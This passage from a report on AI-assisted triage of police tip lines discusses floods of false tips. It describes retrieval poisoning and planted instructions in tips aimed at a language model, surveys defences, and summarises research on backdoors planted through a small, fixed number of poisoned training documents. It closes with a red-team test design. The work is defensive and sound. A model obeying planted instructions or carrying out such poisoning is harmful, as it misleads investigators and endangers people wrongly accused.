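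The margin shrinks if honest tips are vague. If two of the seven mention only a blue car, the station leads by five votes to three. If four are vague, the two places tie. Grouping tips is also risky, because three planted tips among ten could spoil three of the five pairs. Reading each tip alone avoids this, but the model then can't connect a tip that gives half a number plate with another that gives the street.

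On one set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no planted texts, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions. Xiang and colleagues mostly assumed that one text in ten was planted. In tests with known attacks, the attackers' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

Later defences often depend on information that a tip line doesn't have. AstuteRAG compares the retrieved texts with what the model learned in training, according to *RAGSentinel* (2026). That may help with the height of a mountain, but training provides no information about an unsolved disappearance. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) gives more weight to documents that a search engine ranks as reliable, but most people who send tips have no track record. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes clusters of texts that look coordinated, but acknowledges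 that this can also remove honest documents that closely resemble one another.

A defence can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without planted texts, and with and without a defence. Some defences led models to give the attacker's answer when they had not given it without the defence, and warnings in the prompt sometimes made models more likely to endorse that answer. An agency that counted only the attacks its filter stopped would miss both problems.

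### When most of the texts are planted

RobustRAG's guarantee fails once the planted texts outnumber the useful honest ones. With six planted tips and four honest ones, the false answer, the airport, wins six votes to four. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person who had only those texts could not answer correctly.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) accepts that only an outside source of truth can overcome a planted majority, but calls attacks that need a majority impractical because planting and maintaining so many texts is expensive. That assumption is fair for a search engine, where an attacker has to build websites and push them up the rankings, but not for a tip line, where the attacker only has to fill in a form.

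The tests therefore cover much milder conditions than a flood. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and plants one. If an attacker sends ten false tips for every honest one and the software picks ten tips at random, most of the ten will be honest only about once in 12,000 tries. A search for tips about the car would not pick at random, but the attacker's tips would mention the car too.

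Voting is also a poor fit for triage, where the software has to rank many tips rather than answer one question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that guarantees based on majority votes apply to a single decision. When a system selects several texts, a planted one can get onto the list without ranking first. An attacker's false tips could fill most of a list of 50 urgent tips even if the top one was real.

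Having the model read each tip separately is still worthwhile during a flood, because it prevents planted tips, however many there are, from changing how the model summarises or scores a real one. The agency loses only the ability to decide a question by a vote among the tips, and it shouldn't rely on a vote when a camera or a telephone call could answer the question.

### Tips that contain instructions

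A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the tips as text, so a sender can write part of a tip for the software instead of the reviewer, hoping that the model will follow it as an instruction. Filters and warnings will miss some of these attempts. About 10% of attacks still succeeded against the RobustRAG defense, and someone who sends thousands of tips can make an attempt with each one.

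Some attempts will work, so a safer design limits what they can achieve. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) describes a system for analysing records of software agents' actions. The system treats everything in the records as untrusted data and never carries out commands found in them. The model can only choose from a fixed set of operations, which separate software performs.

A tip line could work in a similar way. The model would read one tip at a time and return a category from a fixed list, a score and a short summary. It could not close a tip, contact a field office or change another tip's score. An instruction planted in a tip could then distort only how that tip is handled. Thousands of such tips could still fill the top of the queue, so reviewers would also need to set aside time for low-scoring tips. Summarizing tips in groups is riskier, because one hostile tip could affect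 how the model describes all the others.

Reviewers should always be able to see the original tip beside the summary, because the model may leave out instructions aimed at it, and a person who reads them will learn something about the sender. Such instructions should not lead to automatic rejection of the tip, since an honest person might forward a suspicious message to the police because it contains them.

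### Planted tips in training data

If a planted tip distorts a model's answer, the harm stops once staff remove the tip and ask the question again. The damage lasts longer if the agency later trains a model on its past tips, because deleting the tip from the database doesn't remove what the model learned from it. The FBI's scoring model faces this risk because it was trained on earlier complaints. ICE says its tip tool was not trained on agency data, which would avoid this risk, but planted tips could still distort the tool's answers during use.

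Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents an attacker would need to give a language model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models of different sizes from scratch, and about 250 documents were enough for every size, even though the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, learned from over 40 times as much text as the smallest. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that an agency might do on its own records.

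A tip line isn't necessarily safe just because planted tips are a small percentage of the total. Among two million tips a year, 250 would be one in 8,000. But the result does not mean that 250 false tips would corrupt the FBI's score. The researchers controlled everything in their planted documents, while a score like the FBI's also learns from the decisions that staff attach to each tip, and a sender can influence those decisions only by fooling the staff. The FBI's software may also be much simpler than a language model and learn in a different way.

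Clarke and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that diluting planted training examples with clean ones can strengthen a backdoor, so adding ordinary tips to a flood before training may not make the model safer. In one experiment, the researchers planted lists containing a trigger that was meant to make a model answer in German. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists, the backdoor appeared, and up to a point it grew stronger as they added more.

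Their explanation is that a model needs a contrast to learn what the trigger does. If every list contains the trigger, the model connects the German with lists in general. If it also sees clean lists, it learns to connect the German with the trigger. The effect was strongest when the clean examples had the same task and format as the planted ones, and ordinary tips would match planted tips in both respects. The experiments used small models and did not involve tips, so they can't show how likely this is in practice, but they are still a good reason not to rely on dilution.

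Removing duplicates before training is not enough either. Metales and colleagues trained a small model on a simulated news stream that included lies repeated many times. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it learned from every copy, and 83% when it learned from each claim only once. Copies helped a lie get past the model that decided what to accept, but training on one accepted copy did almost as much damage as training on all of them. An agency should therefore keep tips from a flood out of its training data until someone has checked them, and keep an earlier version of the model in case the check misses something.

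### Stated probabilities during a flood

A model could help reviewers by estimating how likely a tip is to be true, provided its estimates are calibrated, so that about 70% of the tips it rates at 70% prove true. AI systems have become good at estimating probabilities. In a mid-2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, the best AI forecasters nearly matched the professionals.

But that contest did not test whether AI forecasters stay calibrated when some of the evidence is planted. They used ordinary public information, and presumably nobody was sending them thousands of false reports about each question. Shao and colleagues' puzzles are a closer test, and the results suggest that the best models can do the arithmetic if they know how the reports depend on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both matched the exact answer in all 998 puzzles when they had exact figures for dependence.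 When a follow-up replaced those figures with a verbal description, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it in 319 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. The comparison is a little unfair because the exact answer used numbers that the models no longer had, though reviewers facing a flood of false reports won't have those numbers either.

A flood lowers precision and also ruins calibration because it changes the mix of tips, even if the model judges each tip the same way as before. Suppose that in a normal month a model gives 100 tips an 80% chance of being true, and 80 of them are. An attacker then sends 900 similar but false tips, and the model gives those an 80% chance as well. Now only 80 of the 1,000 tips are true, so the model should have given them an 8% chance.

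Staff could correct the rating by investigating a random sample of tips. If they investigated 100 tips rated at 80% and found eight to be true, the actual share of true tips at that rating would probably be between about 4% and 15%. Investigating 100 tips takes far longer than reading them, and some would remain unresolved. Until staff have these results, it would be more honest to show reviewers the tips in order without percentages.

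Averaging several models' answers would help less than it seems. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) reports a test by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families acted as judges. They tended to make the same mistakes, so together they provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Planted evidence may do the most damage when it supports an answer the model was already likely to give. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted a false answer more often if they already leaned towards it. A test that plants random falsehoods will therefore underestimate the danger from a hoaxer who repeats the most popular theory in the newspapers.

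## Experiments on people who review tips with AI help

Agencies that sort tips with AI usually promise that a person will check the result. During a flood of false reports, that person has to notice when many tips come from one source, recognise a real tip after reading hundreds of false ones, and tell good AI advice from bad. Researchers have tested people on similar tasks, mostly with online volunteers and ambulance dispatchers. Their performance depended heavily on what they were shown.

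### Reports that share a source

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil tested whether people discount reports that all rely on one source. They ran five experiments, each with 240 people in the United States. In the first, two groups read four short articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. The four optimistic articles cited four different experts for one group and the same expert for the other. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated the optimistic claim from 0 to 100.

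The table shows how many points higher the ratings were than in the group that read one article on each side.

| Claim | Four different sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy, in news articles | +15 | +13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, in student essays | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, after readers had to recall the sources | +14 | +11 |
| Japan's economy, only readers who had said that different sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
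| A bear at a high school, reported by students | +23 | +4 |

One expert cited four times was almost as persuasive as four experts. The pattern was the same among readers who could pick out every expert's name afterwards, so inattention does not explain it.

Before the fourth experiment, half of the participants said that articles with different sources were more believable. These participants still gave the shared source 14 points more than the baseline. They may have discounted it a little, but the groups were too small to tell whether the gap between 14 and 20 was real. Reviewers could therefore pass a training course on copied reports and still be swayed by such reports.

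The bear experiment is the most similar to reviewing tips, because its sources claimed to have seen something. Four articles that cited the same student raised belief by only 4 points, which may have been chance. People seem to understand that repeating one person's sighting adds no new evidence. But each article named the student, so readers could see that the articles shared a source. Reviewers can't see this from the names if a hoaxer sends 40 tips under 40 names.

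In a later experiment, *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) showed 75 people social media posts about 60 claims and measured how far each person's opinion moved. Posts citing different sources were more persuasive for 22% of people, posts citing the same source were more persuasive for 8%, and the rest showed no clear preference. People were no better at discounting a shared source when the claim was something a witness could have seen, such as a mayor saving a child from a burning building. However, the posts mostly cited news organisations and universities that had looked into the claim, so the experiment did not test how people treat one witness whom others repeat. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), with 78 American adults, also found that most people were insensitive to whether sources were independent.

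Preferring a shared source can be reasonable. If four careful people read several reports and all cite the same one, that report may be the best. This reasoning fails on a tip line, where one hoaxer can write all four messages.

In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people up to ten posts in which experts supported genetically modified crops. After four posts, people were about equally confident whether the posts cited one expert or four. Six more posts citing new experts raised confidence further, but six more citing the same expert did not. A second experiment, with posts that opposed the crops, had a similar result. The two experiments had 132 and 146 participants and covered only one topic. If reviewers behave the same way, the first few copies of a tip will make them more confident in it, but hundreds more will add little.

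In those experiments people read the posts one after another, which made the repeated name easy to notice. Reviewers may read copies of a tip hours apart. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* (2024), tested something closer to that. They showed 718 people news headlines, some repeated several times among others, and asked how true they seemed. Repeated headlines seemed truer than new ones, and it made no difference whether the wording changed or whether one person or several had shared them. People in the first experiment rated the headlines right after reading them, so that experiment cannot show how long the effect would last. The finding is still a good reason to group copies before reviewers read them, because a reviewer who sees an accusation only once is less likely to get used to it.

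Reviewers also need to know why a shared source matters. *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Perfors and Ransom, 2022) found that people took independence into account only when they could see why it was relevant. Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist who has also tested the illusion of consensus, said in Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* that it weakens when people learn how the original sources "used evidence to arrive at their conclusions". A note that 12 tips "may be related" is therefore probably too vague. It would be better to write that all 12 senders describe the same photograph and none of them claims to have seen the van.

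### When real tips become rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who rarely find a target tend to stop looking too soon.

A flood makes real tips rare in the same way. About one in 300 tips to the FBI concerns a threat to life, so an examiner who reads 96 tips a day would see one about every three working days. If an attacker added ten false tips for every ordinary one, the examiner would see a real threat about once every seven weeks and would have good reason to expect the next tip to be false.

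Reading is different from searching a picture, and few people would overlook a plainly worded threat. A reviewer is more likely to miss a tip whose importance depends on one detail in the middle of a long message. The closest evidence involving words comes from emergency calls in Copenhagen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, counted 1,110 cardiac arrests among 169,049 calls, or about one in 150. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, missed 22.5% of the arrests.

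That figure is close to the 30% in the picture experiment, but it does not show that rarity caused the misses. The dispatchers never worked through a period when cardiac arrests were common, so there is no other rate to compare it with. They may have missed some because a caller described the patient badly.

Software can raise the share of real tips among those that people read. In the Utah example, a filter increased the share of real complaints from one in 2,400 to about one in 25. Counting only the hours saved by AI sorting misses this benefit. Real tips are even rarer in the discard pile, and anyone who checks it knows that almost every tip there is false. An agency could reduce this problem by mixing an unlabelled sample of discarded tips into the ordinary queue.

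### Correct alerts that dispatchers did not use

Blomberg and colleagues also tested whether software could help the Copenhagen dispatchers. A program analyzed calls and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the estimate passed a threshold, a random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but those who accepted it were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

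The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the program had detected. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them with an alert and 90.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. They were no faster with the alert. In 22 cases, the dispatcher missed the cardiac arrest despite a correct alert on the screen.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points. The result makes a gain that large unlikely, but a gain of up to about seven points would still fit the data. The trial may also understate the benefit, because the same dispatchers handled both kinds of call and could have learned from the alerts they saw.

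False alarms may explain why the alerts had so little effect, since only 17.8% of them were right. The alerts also appeared while dispatchers were talking to a caller. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the program did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers could not check the reasoning behind an alert.

Alerts during a flood would be wrong more often. At the 4% precision of the Utah filter, reviewers would see 24 false alarms for every real complaint, and they would probably ignore more correct alerts than the dispatchers did. But a reviewer can reread a written tip and does not have a dying patient on the line, so checking an alert before dismissing it should be easier.

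The trial's main comparison cannot show how often false alerts misled dispatchers, because Blomberg and colleagues left out calls if the registry did not confirm a cardiac arrest. The program also failed to process a quarter of all calls during the trial because its servers were too small. A tip line's software could fail for the same reason when a flood of reports begins.

### Advice that dispatchers followed

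Dispatchers in Sweden tested software on a problem more like tip triage, deciding whom to help first when ambulances were short. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher pressed a button, and in about half of the situations the software marked the patient it rated at highest risk. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls and chose a patient.

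The researchers judged each choice by vital signs that ambulance crews or hospital staff recorded later. The ambulance went first to the sickest patient in 68.3% of situations with the marking and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been right in 55.7%, partly because the researchers counted ties as correct.

This is modest evidence that the software helped. The difference was barely statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that filling in the missing vital signs with different random numbers could make it non-significant. They also stopped the study short of the planned 1,500 situations because one of them needed it for a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated the random draw when they did not get the marking, which would suggest that they wanted the advice.

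The dispatchers picked the software's preferred patient in 80.9% of situations when they could see its choice marked, compared with 54% when they could not. They also decided faster with the marking, taking a median of 96 seconds instead of 202. Speed is valuable in a flood of tips, but the dispatchers may also have thought less about each choice.

The published figures allow an estimate of how well dispatchers judged the software's advice. Always following it would have been right in 72.2% of the 660 situations with a marking, about 26 more situations than the dispatchers got right. They rejected the advice about 126 times, so at best they corrected 50 wrong recommendations and rejected 76 right ones. The software was wrong about 183 times, so the dispatchers left at least 133 of its mistakes uncorrected.

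The dispatchers therefore relied on the software both too much and too little. They let most of its mistakes through, and most of the advice they rejected was probably good. Telling them to trust the software more, or to question it more, would fix only one of these problems. However, the estimate is based on treating the vital signs as the right answer, and a dispatcher may sometimes have had a good reason to send help to a patient whose readings looked better.

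The Danish and Swedish trials differ in too many ways to show why the Swedish advice had more influence. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose, while the Danish alert interrupted a call and was usually wrong. An agency that wants reviewers to use its software could reasonably start by copying the Swedish timing.

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, of which only these two were randomised trials. It rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and raised some concerns about bias in the Danish one. It also describes a later study, which found that the Danish program often missed cardiac arrests when callers described misleading symptoms, said the patient was breathing normally or faced a language barrier. Such calls can mislead a person too, so a human reviewer may miss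 the same cases as the software.

### Separate grades for source and content

One way to make reviewers think before they accept a tip is to have them judge the sender and the claim separately, as the Admiralty code requires. But officers in US Army exercises seem to have found this difficult, since they gave the source and the information matching grades in 87% of reports. Matching grades can be correct, because reliable sources tend to give accurate information, but the figure suggests that the second grade often added little to the first.

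The same habit would be a serious problem on a tip line. Most senders would get an F because their reliability is unknown, and reviewers would then give the content a matching 6, which means that its truth can't be judged. A reviewer who marked a tip F6 would have recorded almost nothing about it, even if it contained a number plate that took a minute to check.

Reviewers can also disagree with one another. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which ambulance request was most urgent in 76.5% of cases. When the paramedics were unanimous, agreement rose to 93.8%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from cases on which the paramedics also disagreed with one another. An agency could measure how often its own reviewers disagree by having two of them grade the same 100 tips separately. If they often disagree, a single reviewer's grade is a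 poor standard for judging the software.

Reviewers would probably apply questions with factual answers more consistently than letter or number grades. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a sender is "fairly reliable", but they should agree on whether anyone has spoken to the sender and which details someone has checked.

### Ways to show doubt

Software can express doubt about a tip in several ways. The table uses the example of Harris, the van owner whom callers accused of killing a cyclist.

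| Display | Example | Evidence from people | Problem in a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score or alert | "80% likely" | Alerts without reasons had no significant effect in Copenhagen | False tips can make the percentage far too high |
| Probability range | "5% to 89%" | Neither dispatch trial compared a range with a single figure | The range may be too wide to set an order |
| Label | "Low confidence" | Swedish dispatchers barely reacted to a confidence label | Reviewers may follow the advice anyway |
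| Reason with the original text | "Same phrase as 38 other tips" | Learning how sources used evidence weakened the illusion of consensus | It takes longer to read |
| Refusal to rank | "Not enough information to rank" | A reanalysis of the Swedish trial gives weak support | The software may refuse to rank too many tips |

The Swedish trial provides the most direct evidence on labels. The software marked its choice in red when its confidence was high and in orange when it was low. The choice was right in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, so the colours were informative. But dispatchers followed 81.7% of the red recommendations and 80.3% of the orange ones. They may have thought the colours showed how ill the patient was, since red and orange often signal danger. Or they may have noticed only which patient the software had chosen.

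A percentage can give false reassurance if nobody has checked its calibration, even though it looks more informative. None of the 11 model-development studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed had checked calibration.

A range can show how uncertain an estimate is without showing why. In the Harris example, a 1% chance that one actor sent all three tips is enough to produce a range from 5% to 89%. A reviewer who is also told that the result depends on whether the three senders are separate people knows to check that next.

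The software's reason for a choice is useful only if the reviewer can check it. Language models explain their own choices unreliably, so a reason such as "this tip seems credible because it is detailed" could mislead the reviewer. The software should instead point to a phrase, a time or a record, and show the original tip beside it.

Withholding a ranking avoids influencing the reviewer when the software's ranking would be of little help. Spangler and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had decided the high-confidence cases and the dispatchers' own choices had stood in the rest. This combination would have been right in 71.8% of situations, almost the same as following the software every time. But the dispatchers had seen the orange marking before they made those choices, so the calculation did not test what happens when the software actually withholds a ranking.

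Refusing to rank tips also creates a backlog when there are more tips than people can read. Britain's 101 system can pass doubtful calls to the police because the police intend to answer them. If software left half of the 47,300 tips in the hypothetical FBI flood unranked, there would be 23,650 for 45 reviewers who can together read 4,320 a day. The agency would need to reserve some reviewers for the unranked tips and choose at random which ones they read. Otherwise, tips marked "not enough information to rank" would in effect be discarded.

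### A sample flag

A flag for one tip about Harris could combine the tip's original words with facts a reviewer can check. The details in this example are invented.

| Part of the flag | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Original tip | "Saw Harris in his white van on Mill Lane about nine, front light smashed. Same night as the cyclist." |
| What the sender claims | The sender saw Harris driving on Mill Lane at about 9 pm on the night of the crash, in a van with a broken front light. |
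| What other evidence supports | Vehicle records show that Harris owns a white van. Nothing yet supports the time, place or damage. |
| What may share a source | 41 other tips name Harris. Of these, 38 arrived after a Facebook post and repeat its phrase "front light smashed", as this tip does. The other three arrived before the post and give different details. Nobody has spoken to any of the senders. |
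| Check that would settle it | A petrol station on Mill Lane has a camera. Footage from 8.30 to 9.30 pm should show whether the van passed. The station deletes its footage on Friday. |

The flag gives no overall probability because that number would depend mostly on whether the senders are separate people, which nobody knows yet. The supporting evidence is deliberately modest. Anyone who knows Harris could know that he owns a white van, so the record is only weak evidence that the sender is honest.

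The three earlier tips may be the most valuable information in the flag, and the reviewer can call their senders first. A simple count of 42 tips would hide them, and so would a rule that treated all 42 as copies.

The reviewer has reason to act soon because of the deadline for the footage, regardless of how alarming the sender made the tip sound. The footage would show whether the van was on Mill Lane, but not whether Harris hit the cyclist. If no van appears, the sender may still have mistaken the time, so the reviewer should record what the footage covered instead of just marking the tip false.

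Software could find the matching phrase and arrival times, but a language model might invent a camera or misread a record. Each line of the flag therefore needs a link to its evidence, and an investigator should confirm that the proposed check is possible. A flag takes longer to read than a score, but one flag can cover all 39 tips that repeat the phrase, which would take more than three hours to read separately at five minutes each. The software would still have to show any new detail from the other 38 tips.

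A hostile sender could try to get a true tip flagged by making it look like a copy. If a real witness mentioned the broken light to a friend, someone who wanted to protect Harris could post the same words online before the witness contacted the police. The flag should therefore prompt reviewers to check where the claim came from, and should never automatically lower a tip's priority.

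## How to test a tip-sorting system with a simulated flood

An agency can test how its software and reviewers would handle a flood of false tips before one happens. To do this, it mixes false tips into old ones whose outcomes it knows, then counts how many of the real tips reach a person in time. Nobody appears to have published such a test of a tip line, though agencies may have run some privately. An agency could borrow many methods from researchers who have tested similar work, including legal document review and the sorting of disaster messages and computer security alerts.

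### Real tips from closed cases

The test needs real tips from closed cases, for example 100 that named the offender or led to evidence. Tips that investigators followed at the time are the easiest to find, but staff recognised the value of all of them, so using only these would make software trained to imitate staff look better than it is. The agency should also search its whole archive with hindsight, looking for the convicted person's name, car or address in tips that staff closed. Such a search would recover tips like the call about the future Parkland gunman, which staff closed without passing on.

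Some archives cannot support such a test. The Utah auditor's staff deleted most complaints within weeks. Louisiana State University could not produce basic figures on tips by channel until it had merged records from three systems, the largest of which staff had filled in by hand. Outsiders have sometimes been able to use good archives. *Leakage warning behaviors for mass school violence* (Hendrix, Planty and Cutbush, 2022) analysed tips sent to a state's school safety line.

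Experienced people disagree about which tips are real and useful, as lawyers do about which documents are relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed a law firm's search of 45,004 documents from the opioid industry, in which junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that a senior expert considered relevant. Two investigators should therefore judge each tip separately before the test begins. Removing the tips they disagree about would make the test too easy, so the agency should report results with and without them.

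Famous cases are a poor choice because a language model may have been trained on reports of the trial and recognise the killer's name. Cormack and Grossman similarly warn that results from the opioid documents, which come from a publicised dispute, may not apply to an obscure one. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a checklist for testing language models that screen scientific papers, recommends that testers state whether the model could have seen the test material in training. Replacing the names helps, but a model could still recognise the University of Idaho murders from the other details. It would be safer to use cases that had little press coverage or that ended after the model's training did. The agency should also leave out every case it used to train its own software.

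### False tips and the people who write them

Testers should run the same set of real tips three times, with one, ten and a hundred false tips for each real tip. If reviewers can read at most 500 tips, the three runs test quite different things.

| False tips per real tip | Tips in the queue | Real tips found by reading 500 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100, because reviewers read everything |
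| 10 | 1,100 | about 45 |
| 100 | 10,100 | about 5 |

When false tips outnumber useful ones a hundred to one, ranking the tips in effect screens out those near the bottom. Some of the false tips should be sincere mistakes from the archive, since a queue of only lies and useful tips would be easier to sort than a real one.

The false tips should come from increasingly skilled attackers. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker with the system owner's permission. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* treats the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they know, as the central idea in planning such an exercise.

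| Attacker | False tips | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Copier | One message, sent thousands of times | Whether the software groups identical tips |
| Rewriter | One claim in thousands of wordings | Whether it groups tips by meaning |
| Inventor | Many different claims, calmly written, with details from the news | Whether it ranks real tips above plausible lies |
| Adapter | Plausible tips, revised after seeing how the system responds | How far results fall once the attacker has learned |

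The result for an attacker who adapts depends on what the testers let that attacker see. An ordinary sender might see only an automatic reply, a callback or a report of police activity, while a corrupt employee might see every score. It is worth running both versions to learn how much the agency relies on secrecy. For example, the system might find 60 of the 100 real tips against an outsider but only 30 against an insider.

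An attacker who wants to mislead investigators may need only a few messages, as the Yorkshire Ripper hoaxer did. In one run, testers should therefore limit the red team to four tips and count how many real tips investigators rule out because of them. If detectives also use software that answers questions from the tip database, the red team should also try poisoned retrieval, which means planting tips designed to make the software give wrong answers.

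Testers should run the simulated flood on a separate copy of the system that can't send email, open a case or dispatch officers. They should keep simulated tips away from live lines because a false homicide tip from a company's test reached the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Each simulated tip also needs a mark that the software and reviewers can't see, so that staff can remove the tip afterwards from any records they might use for training.

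### Fair comparisons

A system's recall is hard to judge without a baseline. Any useful system should beat reading tips at random. Without software, many offices would read tips in order of arrival, so that is a second baseline, but its results depend on timing. If the flood starts an hour before the real tips arrive, nearly all the real tips will be at the back of the queue, so testers should vary when the flood starts.

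People working without the software should get the same number of paid hours as people working with it. At five minutes each, 500 reviews take about 42 hours. The group without software should be free to skim, search for words or split the queue by subject, as they would in a real emergency. Some of them may do much better than they would by reading tips at random, especially when the false tips are obvious jokes.

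Testers should also include a simple program that needs little computing power. In the opioid search, Cormack and Grossman found that a method about ten years old performed about as well as the generative AI tool. The older method learned from 2,000 documents that junior lawyers had already judged. After less than an hour of preparation, it trained and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

The law firm's comparison in the same search was flawed. It reported 88% recall for the AI tool and 64% for its established software, but the 88% was based on everything the AI tool had selected and the 64% only on documents that junior lawyers had also accepted. When Cormack and Grossman applied the lawyers' decisions to both, the established software had 64% recall and the AI tool 59.5%. Without the lawyers' decisions, the established software had 97% recall and the AI tool 88%, although the established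 software would have required far more review. An agency would make the same mistake if it compared the tips its software marked with the tips its examiners referred.

### What to measure

Six measures cover the main ways in which triage can fail.

| Measure | How to count it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at fixed review capacity | Real tips among the 500 that people read, divided by all real tips | Including tips that the software marked but nobody had time to read |
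| Time until a real tip is read | Share of real tips that people read within an hour, a day and a week | Averaging only the tips that somebody read |
| False tips pursued | False tips on which staff would have opened an inquiry | Ending the test at the software's ranking |
| People wrongly named | Number of different innocent people in those inquiries | Treating 20 tips about 20 people like 20 tips about one |
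| Calibration | Share of tips that prove real at each stated probability | Checking only the quiet run |
| Differences between tipsters | Change in a tip's position when the language or type of sender changes | Comparing groups that are too small |

Average waiting times can hide most of the harm because they leave out tips that nobody reads. Suppose reviewers read 30 of 100 real tips within an hour and never reach the other 70. The average wait for the tips they read is less than an hour. Reporting that they read 30% of the real tips within a day is much more informative because it accounts for the unread tips.

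To count false tips pursued and people wrongly named, reviewers have to decide what they would do about each tip without acting on it. The false tips should accuse only invented people. An agency could score perfectly on both measures by pursuing nothing, so it should always report them alongside recall.

A flood can ruin calibration, so testers need to calculate it separately for each ratio of false to real tips. If the software can correct its estimates during the run, they should record how many tips it handled before correcting them.

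Recall is hard to compare across languages mainly because some languages have few tips. If 20 of the real tips are in Spanish and reviewers find 16, recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. A ten-point difference from English could easily be chance. Testers can learn more by writing each of the 100 real tips in several versions and running each set separately against the same flood. Fluent speakers should write the Spanish versions, including some with spelling mistakes, because machine translation may be tidier than what people send. Other versions could come from a child, an anonymous sender or somebody who describes the events out of order. If reviewers find 80 of the English tips and 65 of the Spanish ones, the facts in the tips cannot explain the gap, because they are the same in both languages.

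The overall figures are uncertain too. In the opioid search, the AI tool's 88% recall had a confidence interval of 78% to 94%, because the expert had found only 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000. If a system finds 80 of 100 real tips, the interval is about 71% to 87%, which is narrow enough to distinguish it from a system that finds 30 but not from one that finds 75. Testers should also run several floods by each attacker and report the worst result as well as the average.

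*LLM4SCREENLIT* asks testers of software intended for real use to set the largest acceptable share of missed evidence in advance and justify it with the people affected. A tip line could do the same with victims' groups and investigators. Without a limit set beforehand, managers who have already paid for a system may decide that whatever it scored was good enough.

### A worked example

Suppose the queue contains 100 real tips and 10,000 false ones, and reviewers can read 500. The figures for random reading follow from these numbers, but those for the ranker, the software that orders the tips, are assumptions.

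| Method | Real tips found | Share of reviewed tips that are real | Real tips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reading | about 5 | 1% | about 95 |
| Ranker, crude flood (assumed) | 80 | 16% | 20 |
| Ranker, adaptive flood (assumed) | 30 | 6% | 70 |

Random reading would usually find between one and nine real tips. Even against the adaptive attacker, the ranker finds about six times as many. But an agency that tested only against crude copies would expect to find 80 real tips in an actual flood and might find 30.

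The adaptive attacker also influences which 70 real tips the reviewers miss. Suppose four of the real tips name the same killer. With random reading, reviewers have about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them, and the attacker can change that only by sending more tips. With the ranker, the attacker could write false tips designed to outrank those four. Reviewers might then find 30 real tips about other people every time and never see any about the killer. The agency should report the number of cases in which reviewers read at least one real tip, as well as the total number of real tips read across all cases.

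### Reserving reviews for random draws

The agency could limit this influence by choosing 400 tips to review by rank and the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,700. To estimate how many fewer real tips reviewers would find, suppose the real tips are spread evenly through the ranker's top 500.

| Use of the 500 reviews | Crude flood | Adaptive flood |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the ranking | 80 real tips | 30 real tips |
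| 400 follow the ranking and 100 are random | about 64 | about 25 |

Reserving reviews for random draws makes reviewers miss about 16 real tips in the crude flood and five in the adaptive one. The true loss would probably be smaller, because a good ranker places more of the real tips near the top, so reviewers miss fewer when they stop at 400. In either flood, reviewers find less than one real tip a day on average among the random draws.

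In return, every tip that the ranker places too low still has about a 1% chance of being read. That is very little for any one witness. The greater benefit is that the agency may notice that its ranker is failing. In the adaptive flood, 100 random draws contain no real tips on about 45% of days, so the agency can learn little from one day's results. If the flood continued at the same level for a week, however, 700 draws would contain five or six real tips on average, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%.

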